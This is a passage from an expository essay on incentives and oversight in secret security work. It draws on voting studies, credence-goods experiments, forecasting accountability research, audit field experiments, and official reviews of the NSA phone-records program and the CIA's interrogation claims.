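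Politicians can work this out too. A public-spirited incumbent who wants another term may leave necessary defenses unbuilt, and a corrupt one may hold back if another term is worth more than the kickback. When nobody builds, voters can't learn anything about an incumbent's character from inaction. They know that the town is badly protected, but they have no reason to think a challenger would be better, and anyone who started building would look corrupt. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, also read Gailmard and Patty's argument as being about voters who fear that officials will misuse prevention funds.

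These voters already make no mistakes, so making them more intelligent or better educated would not solve the problem. An independent engineer who could tell the town when it needed defenses would solve it, because an honest incumbent could then build them without arousing suspicion. Secret agencies can rarely supply such an independent assessment, since evidence of the threat is usually secret too.

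### Agencies that always want more power

Elected politicians often rely on the agencies themselves to say which powers they need. Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, models an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organization that respond to each other and to the level of privacy protection. He finds that weaker privacy protection does not necessarily make the public safer, and that the agency always wants less privacy, even when this would make attacks more likely.

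An agency that dislikes attacks might still want a change that causes more of them, possibly because it also cares about its workload. Suppose that with strong privacy rules the agency spends 3 units of effort and the chance of an attack is 10 percent. With weak rules it spends only 1 unit, but the chance of an attack is 11 percent once both sides have adjusted. If the agency loses 100 units in an attack, its expected losses are 3 + 10 = 13 under strong rules and 1 + 11 = 12 under weak ones, so it prefers weak rules. The public might lose 1,000 units in an attack, so the same change raises its expected loss from 100 to 110, before counting the lost privacy.

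If Dragu is right, legislators can learn nothing about the value of a new surveillance power from an agency's request for it, because the agency would ask whether or not the power was valuable. They would need to know the agency's reasons, which raises Sagar's gatekeeper problem. The result depends on Dragu's assumptions about what agencies want, and an agency head who feared scandal or cared a lot about civil liberties might not fit them.

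### Legal limits that can make people safer

Dragu and Polborn (2014), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, accept that voters want security and that the executive wants reelection, but show that it doesn't follow that the executive will avoid harsh measures that don't work, or that legal limits would only get in its way. That inference is a common argument for giving the executive a free hand.

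Their model has a citizen, an executive and an ethnic or religious community in which terrorists have roots. The executive chooses a level *s* of repressive measures, such as profiling, coercive interrogation or surveillance of the community. The community chooses a level *i* of help, for example by reporting suspicious activity or arguing against extremists. Raising either level lowers the probability of an attack, *p*(*s*, *i*). The community wants to prevent attacks, but it cares less about doing so the more repression it suffers. Because the measures are secret, the executive and the community choose at the same time. The citizen sees only whether an attack happened, then votes.

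An attack causes the executive a direct loss, plus a loss equal to the value of office multiplied by the fall in its chance of reelection. When office becomes more valuable or voters become less forgiving, the total loss rises and the executive increases *s*. The community expects this and helps less. If the loss of help matters more than the extra repression, stronger electoral pressure leads to more attacks.

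The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They use *p* = 0.4 − 0.1*s* − 0.1*i*, with community help of *i* = 2 − *s*²/2. The executive loses *s*²/2 from repression, so it chooses *s* equal to one tenth of what it would lose from an attack, unless a legal limit stops it.

| Cost of an attack to the executive | Legal limit on *s* | Repression, *s* | Community help, *i* | Chance of an attack |
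|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.5 | 1.88 | 16.25% |
| 10 | None | 1 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 20 | None | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 15% |

Pressure from voters helps at first, as the loss from an attack rises from 5 to 10. When it rises to 20, the executive represses so heavily that the community stops helping, and the country is less safe than under a more relaxed executive. A legal limit at *s* = 1 prevents this harm while keeping the benefit of the pressure.

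The limit even helps the executive. If it loses 20 from an attack, its total expected loss from attacks and repression is 6 without the limit and 3.5 with it. The executive could not achieve this by promising to behave, because the community can't see what it does in secret. But this secrecy also tempts the executive to break the limit. If the community trusts the limit and keeps helping at 1.5, an executive that secretly raises *s* to 2 cuts the chance of an attack to 5 percent and its own loss to 3. A limit therefore works only if the community believes that somebody can detect and stop violations. Judges and inspectors may be able to do this, because they would have to check what officers did, not how many attacks were prevented.

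The crucial assumption is that repression makes communities less willing to help. Dragu and Polborn cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain, which found that willingness to cooperate with counterterrorism depended mainly on whether people saw it as legitimate. They also cite studies of Israel, Spain, Italy and several other countries where repressive tactics appear to have harmed security. This evidence supports the assumption that the effect exists, but doesn't establish that it is large enough to outweigh what the repression achieves. That balance will differ from one measure to the next. Monitoring foreign computer networks, for instance, might reduce cooperation very little.

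Dragu and Polborn's model predicts a different mistake from Bueno de Mesquita's. A government will neglect secret work if its voters reward visible measures. If they look only at whether an attack happened, it has a reason to do secret work but may do too much of the harshest kind. Predicting which mistake a government will make therefore requires knowing what its voters respond to.

### What American voters rewarded

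Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year.

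Some counties always favor one party or have more floods, so Healy and Malhotra compared changes within the same county over time. Because some elections go badly for the president's party everywhere, they also removed whatever all counties had in common in a given year. They controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each additional vote. Preparedness spending had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative.

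That would be reasonable if preparedness were a waste of money, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its value. Counties where preparedness spending rose by 1 percent over two election cycles had about 0.105 percent less damage in the next. Disasters did an average of $47 billion of damage in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so a reduction of that size saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in one cycle alone.

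Flood defenses last longer than four years, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 percent depreciation and 4 percent interest a year, which makes each four-year cycle's savings worth about 68 percent of the previous cycle's. Adding up all future cycles brings the value of a dollar spent to about $15.

The $15 figure appears often in later work, usually without its margin of error. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27, and even $3 would justify the spending. But as they point out, the figure is an average over past projects, and if the government had already picked the most urgent ones, the next project would save less.

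Healy and Malhotra compared the effects of equal percentage increases in relief and preparedness spending. Relief budgets were almost 16 times as large, so a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending was a much smaller sum, and might win fewer votes even if voters valued both equally. However, they checked whether voters responded to especially large preparedness projects, and found no sign of it.

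Healy and Malhotra consider why voters didn't reward preparedness. One possible explanation is that nobody can see how much damage a flood would have done without the levee. Another is that projects outlast the politicians who start them, but voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters may also forget, but looking only at the year before the election gave similar results.

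The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, even though people could see the work being done. This makes it less convincing that voters fail to reward prevention only because they can't see the damage it avoids. Perhaps they reward direct payments and ignore most other disaster spending, whether before or after the disaster. Preparedness money seldom went to individuals, and the estimate for the part that did is too imprecise to show whether voters would have rewarded it.

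### What Americans say about prevention

Gilens and colleagues doubted that anyone could learn what voters want from spending and election results alone, so they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent said the government should prioritize preventing disasters, and 20 percent said it should prioritize relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

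Answers like these can be cheap. Almost anyone will agree that prevention is better than cure, so the researchers tried several ways of finding out whether people meant it:

- Before mentioning the distinction, they asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30 percent mentioned prevention and 33 percent mentioned relief.
- They gave people a list of reasons for the opposite view. Support for putting prevention first fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while support for putting relief first fell from 0.61 to 0.55.
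- They described governors running for reelection who had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on prevention or relief, or had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

The governor experiment comes closest to testing Gailmard and Patty's prediction that voters punish politicians who spend more on prevention, and its result was the opposite. Respondents also didn't find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the governors were hypothetical, and the survey stated as fact that the money had gone to prevention. A real voter who sees a governor sign a large construction contract has to decide whether the money is really going to prevention.

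Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were proposals that legislatures had put to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all such proposals over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 percent. Campaigners may also have waited until after a flood to put some of these measures to a vote. Still, voters agreed to pay for dams, flood control and stronger school buildings.

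Another survey suggests that opinions depend partly on what people know about costs and benefits. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that the median respondent gave preparedness 48 percent, far more than its share of federal spending. The survey also described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, and randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support varied with the price, and information about how well prevention worked also changed people's views. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

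### Whether the two findings conflict

Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted after the government had spent money, whether or not those voters had heard about the spending. Gilens and colleagues measured what people prefer when somebody tells them about the spending. Both results can be true if voters want prevention but rarely find out who provided it, which is the explanation Gilens and colleagues favor. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, whereas few journalists report on levee maintenance. Legislators who wrongly think voters don't care about prevention also have little reason to publicize it.

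The two studies disagree about the public's values. Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters care about the cure and not the prevention, but the surveys make that hard to accept as a general claim. Still, a politician who wants to win the next election depends on what voters know. If they don't notice the levee, it doesn't help the politician that they would have approved of it. A good way to settle the question would be to tell randomly chosen voters what their own representative had actually spent on prevention, and then see how they vote.

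Both studies concern open programs. Anyone can look up a flood-control budget or visit a dam, and a journalist or an opponent can expose a governor who lies about it. If ignorance is why voters fail to reward open prevention, publicity might fix much of the problem. A security service can't publicize its informers, and voters couldn't independently check a general claim that it had spent the money well. Neither study distinguishes visible from secret spending, so neither tests Bueno de Mesquita's prediction that governments will favor barriers over informers.

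Defense is closer to secret work, and Gilens and colleagues compare it with disaster prevention. Both prepare for uncertain threats and benefit whole communities, and spending on both is hard to monitor and easy to misuse. Americans strongly support spending on both, so they are evidently willing to pay for protection even when they see little from it day to day. This helps the budgets of secret agencies but gives their staff no particular reason to work hard, because an idle agency can appeal to the same support as a diligent one.

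## Experiments on agents whose results cannot be checked

Unlike surveys and election results, an experiment can show how often agents cheat when the people who rely on them cannot check their work, as long as the researchers know the right answer. Economists have run such experiments with students, repair shops, dentists, road builders and auditors, and psychologists have run one with people who forecast world events.

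### Credence goods

A mechanic tells a driver that her car needs a new engine. She pays, and the car runs again, but she still doesn't know whether a tune-up would have been enough. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that the customer's worry does not disappear after paying the bill. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a service like this, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a wine by drinking it, but has to take the mechanic's word.

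The seller can cheat such a customer in three ways, and each has a counterpart in secret work:

- Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem. A mechanic leaves the brakes unsafe, or a security service ignores a real plot.
- Overtreatment is doing more than the problem requires. A mechanic replaces a sound engine, or a government imposes a curfew against an invasion that nobody had planned.
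- Overcharging is billing for work that the seller never did. A mechanic charges for a filter she didn't change, or an officer claims expenses for an informer who doesn't exist.

Prevention is harder to buy than most repairs, because a customer can be fine without any treatment. De Jaegher (2007), in *Expert Incentives*, explains why this matters by comparing a lawyer with a dentist. In the lawyer's case, a neighbor's tree has fallen into a client's garden, and the client will get nothing unless the lawyer wins in court. If the client pays only for a win, the lawyer has no reason to take a hopeless case and good reason to work hard on a promising one.

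The dentist's patient has no toothache yet. Without a root canal, he has an even chance of getting one. If he needs the treatment, it works three times in four when the dentist is careful and half the time when she is careless. With de Jaegher's figures scaled up, avoiding the toothache is worth $1,200 to the patient, and treatment costs the dentist $600 if she is careful and $400 if she is careless. If he offers her $800 on condition that no toothache follows, a careful dentist breaks even on a tooth that needs treatment, because ¾ × $800 = $600. But a dentist who carelessly treats a healthy tooth makes $400 every time. To stop her from inventing a problem, the patient would also have to pay her $400 for correctly saying that the tooth is healthy.

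That arrangement is worth an average of $550 to him, less than the $600 he would get by never seeing a dentist. A flat fee of $400 for treatment, whatever the outcome, is worth $700 to him. The dentist is then careless, but she no longer gains by treating healthy teeth. The flat fee is hard to maintain because, once she has told him that the tooth is bad, he would do better to switch to the $800 bonus. If she expects him to switch, she will recommend treatment for healthy teeth. De Jaegher therefore thinks that legal and ethical limits on payment by results can protect clients.

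A bonus for calm years has the same defect. It would reward a security service for treating harmless people as plotters, because a country that faces no threat will stay calm however badly the service works.

### A market in the laboratory

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students play buyers and sellers for real money. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had an even chance of needing a minor or a major repair and didn't know which. The seller posted a price for each kind, and the buyer decided whether to trade. If he traded, the seller learned which repair he needed, then chose which to provide and which price to charge. A minor repair cost her 2 points and a major one 6. The buyer paid the price either way, but received 10 points only if the repair was sufficient. Anyone who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

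The researchers varied four conditions, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to provide a repair that solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, the buyer could see which repair the seller had done, and she could charge only for that one. He still couldn't see whether he had needed it.
- With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had met before.
- With competition, buyers could choose among four sellers.

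Sellers could not undertreat buyers under liability or overcharge them under verifiability, so the table gives the rate of each kind of cheating only where it was possible. The undertreatment rate is the share of buyers needing a major repair who got a minor one. The overcharging rate is the share of buyers who paid for a major repair among those who needed and got a minor one.

| Market | Undertreatment, no safeguard | Overcharging, no safeguard | Undertreatment, verifiability only | Overcharging, liability only |
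|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 53% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| Reputation | 56% | 62% | 38% | 70% |
| Competition | 73% | 79% | 53% | 70% |
| Reputation and competition | 64% | 62% | 36% | 66% |

Economic theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market work perfectly, but only liability came close. Without reputation or competition, players achieved 18 percent of the possible gains from trade when they had neither liability nor verifiability, 84 percent with liability alone, and 16 percent with verifiability alone. In the last case, buyers would have earned more by staying out of the market.

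Verifiability failed largely because of the prices sellers chose. At 6 points for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, a seller earns 4 points either way and has no reason to cheat. But sellers most often set prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally if the seller were honest, yet give her 4 points for a minor repair and only 2 for a major one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier suggested that a mechanic could reassure customers by putting the replaced parts in the trunk, but Dulleck and colleagues withdrew that advice after the experiment.

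An overseer who confirms from the files that a service carried out the operations it reported is much like a customer looking at old car parts. The files can expose invented operations, but the agency can still choose easy ones. If the files contain enough evidence about the threat, a good overseer can do better than the students by asking whether the work suited it.

Liability, the remedy that worked in the laboratory, is the hardest to copy outside it. The researchers imposed it by removing the option of an insufficient repair from the seller's screen. A government can't remove a security service's option to do inadequate work, so it would have to punish failures afterwards. But Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability requires an outcome that others can verify. Even in medicine, a court may be unable to tell whether a patient is still in pain.

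Reputation also had a limited effect. Without other safeguards, it increased trade from 45 to 63 percent of possible transactions, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had a large effect. This may be because buyers in those experiments always discovered when a seller had cheated them.

Reputation probably gives secret agencies an even weaker incentive. A seller who always does the minor repair fails half her customers, so she has only a 1 in 16 chance of serving four in a row without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, an idle agency that lets an attack through in 2 percent of years has about a 92 percent chance of going four years without an attack.

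Still, 27 percent of sellers in the market with no safeguards provided the right repair in all 16 rounds. About as many did only minor repairs and always charged the higher price. The honest sellers support Besley and Ghatak's assumption that some agents care about more than money, but buyers could not tell in advance which kind of seller they would meet.

### Broken computers and healthy teeth

Students who earn an average of 14 euros in an afternoon may not behave like professionals with a business to run, so other researchers have tested real sellers who did not know they were in an experiment.

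For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers to Austrian repair shops. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), they visited 61 shops with machines that all had the same planted fault, a bad memory module. They used the same script each time, except that half the customers mentioned having insurance for the repair. The average bill was about 70 euros without insurance and more than 80 percent higher with it.

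The shops presumably expected insured customers to care less about the price. A legislative committee that approves a secret budget also spends other people's money, and it has no equivalent of the uninsured customer's bill for judging what the work should have cost.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. The Journalist's Resource describes him as a man in his twenties with nearly perfect teeth and a recent X-ray. Twenty-eight percent of the dentists, or about 50, recommended treatment. These recommendations were significantly more common among dentists who could offer an early appointment, which Gottschalk and colleagues used as a sign of spare capacity.

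The researchers did not choose which dentists had empty waiting rooms, so the cause could be something else, such as bad dentists attracting few patients. But if spare capacity does lead experts to find more problems, a security service that has just expanded might find more plots for the same reason. A rise in investigations would then be weak evidence that the danger had grown.

A later version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* also reports that, in standard visits, dentists recommended less unnecessary treatment when the patient seemed to have a higher social status. Experts may therefore be more honest with clients they think are well informed or well connected. An agency could likewise give its minister a more honest account than it gives the public, so the minister's satisfaction doesn't show that the public is getting an honest account.

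Both experiments also measured dishonesty and incompetence together, without separating them. A dentist who recommends a needless filling may want the money or may have misread the X-ray. The reason matters little to a patient about to lose part of a healthy tooth, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know it, because a new payment rule won't stop a dentist from misreading X-rays.

### Judging forecasters by results or by method

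Intelligence analysts do not sell anything to the people they advise, and it often becomes clear later whether their forecasts were right. Their managers can hold them accountable for whether they were right (outcome accountability), for how they reached their views regardless of the outcome (process accountability), or for both.

Laboratory research had mostly favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a 2014 review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, cites experiments in which people who had to explain their methods paid closer attention, gave more realistic probabilities and were less likely to keep spending on a failing project. But these people usually did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to think carefully about how to defend themselves. Employees normally know what their bosses like, and Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability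 could then encourage them to copy accepted practice even when it is bad.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested the different systems for ten months in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored. They gave 1,850 volunteers up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The volunteers stated probabilities, wrote down their reasons and could update their forecasts until the answer was known. All had the same training in forecasting, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three systems:

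- Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted.
- Under process accountability, half of a forecaster's score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were.
- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, they squared the gap between the forecast and the truth for each answer and added the two squares. A forecaster who gives 75 percent to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50 percent forecast scores 0.5, and a forecast that gives 100 percent to the wrong answer scores 2.

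They then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that a forecaster answering yes-or-no questions would have to assign to the right answer every time to get the same score.

| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
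| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| None | 0.41 | 55% |

The last row is the least reliable. The people who answered to nobody were recruited separately, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this group was not randomly assigned. The group also had no training, although training made no significant difference in a separate comparison of forecasters under outcome accountability.

The gap between outcome and process accountability was smaller for individuals than for group averages, at 0.018 points, and it was not statistically significant on an alternative measure of accuracy. Individuals under the two systems did about equally well on early questions, but those under outcome accountability did better on later ones. The gap widened by an estimated 0.041 points, more than twice its average size. This change could easily have been missed in a short laboratory session. Individuals under hybrid accountability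 did about as well as those under outcome accountability.

Forecasters under process accountability made somewhat worse forecasts themselves, but the reasons they wrote helped more of their readers. Other forecasters who read those reasons changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for hybrid and 8.2 percent for outcome accountability. These changes were improvements in 85 percent of cases, and the average improvement was about the same whichever system the writer worked under. An agency whose analysts depend on each other's work might reasonably accept that trade-off, or use the hybrid system and lose little accuracy or help to readers.

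The result fits Prat's argument that an expert who wants to look competent may hide her opinion. In every group, forecasters who said they used the recommended methods were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst of the three. Perhaps some people followed the guidelines just to get a good score. Chang and colleagues add that they tried only one version of process accountability, and that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have changed the ranking.

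The tournament was unusually favorable to outcome accountability, because every question had a definite answer and forecasters under that system received new accuracy scores about three times a month. They also could not affect the events they forecast. If an intelligence analyst gives an 80 percent chance of an attack, and her government acts on the warning and stops it, her Brier score is 1.28, where lower is better. A colleague who put the chance at 10 percent scores 0.02, although the attack would have gone ahead if the government had relied on his forecast. Scoring real intelligence forecasts therefore works best on events that the government will not try to change.

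### Roads in Indonesia and smoke in Gujarat

Governments usually respond to doubtful work by sending auditors. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this response in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Before construction began, he told a random selection of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 percent.

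Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. After the villages had finished, his engineers dug into the roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and his team surveyed local prices and wages. They then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of claimed spending that was missing by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 percent to 19 percent.

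Audits thus prevented almost a third of the losses, but they also changed how officials profited, since more of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects.

Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. On average this had little effect on losses. It reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, which fits his view that people monitor best when they have a personal stake. A worker wants his own pay, but the loss from missing gravel is spread across the whole village, so no one has much reason to pursue it. Citizens have a similarly small personal stake in how a secret service spends its budget, and unlike the villagers, they can't inspect what the money bought.

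Auditors can fail too, especially if they work for the people they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. In about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system:

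1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers revisited some plants without warning and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. The engineers' own measurements showed that about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

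Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Secret agencies also don't pay the judges and legislators who oversee them. But those overseers depend on the agencies for briefings, access to files and sometimes later careers, which could also make them lenient. The Gujarat result is a good reason to have someone other than the inspected party choose the inspectors, and to check a sample of the inspectors' work.

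### When nobody can repeat the measurement

In each of these experiments, somebody knew the truth or could measure it. The computer researchers had planted the fault themselves, and Olken could dig up the road. Some secret work can be checked in the same way. An inspector can count the vehicles an agency says it has bought, or stage intrusions at guarded sites to see whether the sentries notice.

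Preventing a plot is different because the agency itself may not know whether the danger was real. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) tested a milder version of this problem in the laboratory by making sellers unsure what their customers needed. Customers got the right service less often and traded less. The researchers still knew the correct diagnosis, so they could count the mistakes.

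The Gujarat system would be hard to apply to a broken-up plot because no inspector can observe what the plotters would have done. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings because they are measuring the same smoke. Suppose a government pays an inspector more when her estimate of a plot's chance of success matches a second inspector's. Both could earn the bonus by reading the evidence carefully and reaching the same conclusion, but it would be easier for both to adopt the figure in the agency's file.

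## Claimed successes checked against classified files

Inspectors can't measure a foiled plot directly, but a reviewer with a security clearance can check whether an agency's files support its public claims. American and British reviewers have done this several times since 2009 and found much stronger support for some claims than for others.

### Fifty-four cases and the telephone records

In June 2013 *The Guardian* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. They showed that the NSA was collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The government justified the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September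 2001.

NSA analysts started from a "seed", a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism, and could follow its contacts for three steps. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would bring in 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 numbers. With that much data, analysts could find some connection to many investigations.

Within two weeks of the leak, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee that the newly exposed surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events" since 2001. The agencies then gave Congress a list of 54 cases. The list covered both the phone records program and Section 702, under which agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, but people often described it as 54 plots that the phone records had stopped. By Alexander's count, 42 of the cases were plots and the other 12 involved support for terrorists,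 such as money. Only 13 had any link to the United States, and the phone records had played a part in 12.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan, five-member body within the executive branch, had access to the classified information behind the list of claimed successes. Its chairman, David Medine, described the review to the House Judiciary Committee in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). Five agencies and departments briefed the members, who also watched a demonstration at the NSA and read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports. The members let the agencies correct the facts in a draft on the program's effectiveness, but didn't show them the conclusions. Medine said the agencies had cooperated fully.

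The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program's phone records had made a "concrete difference in the outcome" of an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without the records.

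The records gave investigators more leads on people they already suspected, though the FBI had mostly gathered the same information itself. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection, so investigators could work on something else. The Board thought these benefits too small to justify keeping everyone's calling history, and argued that the burden of proof lay with the government.

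Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed that the program was illegal and that the government should end it. They also objected to how the majority judged its value. Brand argued that a preventive program should be judged over a longer period, and that its worth can't depend on whether it has already been the key to stopping an attack. Cook gave more weight than the majority did to the program's use in ruling people out and deciding which leads to follow first. Both arguments are reasonable, but Brand's is hard to test, because supporters of a program that has achieved nothing so far can always say it will prove useful later.

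Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014) reported that the White House rejected the finding that the program was illegal. The White House said less in defense of the 54 cases. A group of experts appointed by President Obama had already concluded that the phone records were not essential to preventing attacks, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Officials had publicly presented the one remaining success, Moalin's case, as proof that the program worked. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the collection of phone records had been illegal. The judges had read the classified files, and wrote that if officials had given the impression that the phone records were important to the case, the files did not support that impression.

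This shows that at least some secret work can be judged. The reviewers needed to know only what the FBI already had, which they could find in its files, and not what would have happened without the phone records.

### Fifteen reports for $100 million

After 2015 the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed court approval to get those of a suspect and the suspect's contacts. The Board reviewed this smaller program too, but the NSA had already suspended it in early 2019 because of problems complying with the law.

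This time the Board could count the intelligence reports that used the records. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, the NSA produced 15 between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't have from elsewhere. After one of them, the FBI looked into a person and decided to take no further action. The other concerned a telephone number that the authorities already knew, and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

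*The New York Times* reported that the program had cost about $100 million, or about $50 million for each report that contained something new. That doesn't show whether the program was worthwhile, since one investigation could in principle be worth $100 million. But it let Congress compare the program with other uses of the money, which the list of 54 cases didn't allow because it gave no costs.

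The NSA had stopped using the program, but the administration still asked Congress to make its legal authority permanent in case the program became useful again. Keeping an unused power has few drawbacks for the agency itself. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

### The CIA's twenty successes

After September 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), America's foreign intelligence service, held suspected terrorists in secret prisons. It used harsh methods on some of them, including keeping them awake for days and waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. CIA officials told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that these methods had produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that saved lives. Justice Department lawyers relied on such claims when they approved the methods.

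Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years checking the claimed successes and read more than six million pages of CIA records. They worked in a building the CIA provided, on computers it had set up. CIA employees searched the part of the network the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director, John Brennan, later apologized. The staff used records of earlier interviews instead of interviewing CIA officers themselves, because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation.

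The committee published a summary of its study in December 2014. For the study, its staff examined the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently. They applied the CIA's own standard, which was whether the prisoner had supplied information during or after the harsh methods that the government did not already have. They concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the success had no connection with anything the prisoner said during or after the harsh treatment. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

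One of the best-known examples was the capture of Jose Padilla, an American whom officials accused of planning to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb". The CIA credited the capture to the interrogation of a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah. The files showed that he had told FBI agents about Padilla in April 2002, more than three months before the CIA began using its approved harsh methods on him in August. The CIA had also concluded early on that the dirty bomb plot would not work, and Padilla's ideas about nuclear weapons came partly from a satirical article on the internet.

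The CIA accepted some of the criticism and admitted that it had kept citing the dirty bomb plot for years after deciding the plot was not serious. But it maintained that prisoners who went through the harsh methods had supplied useful intelligence, including on the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. According to the committee, most of the valuable information about the courier came from other sources, and the prisoner who gave the best account did so before the CIA used the methods on him. The CIA replied that another prisoner had been the first to describe the man as bin Laden's courier, and had done so after harsh treatment.

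The committee's Republican minority wrote that the program had saved lives. They criticized the staff for reaching conclusions without interviewing the people involved. They also disputed the dates in the Padilla case, because interrogators had already kept Abu Zubaydah awake for most of several days when he talked to the FBI in April. Whether he talked before the harsh methods began therefore depends on whether that sleep deprivation counts as one of them. Although the files can establish when he talked, they cannot establish what made him talk.

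In its reply, the CIA took no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence in another way, and called the answer "unknowable". That may well be true, but the CIA had spent years telling the government's lawyers that the intelligence was otherwise unavailable, which it could not have known if the answer is unknowable.

### Two reviews that favored the agencies

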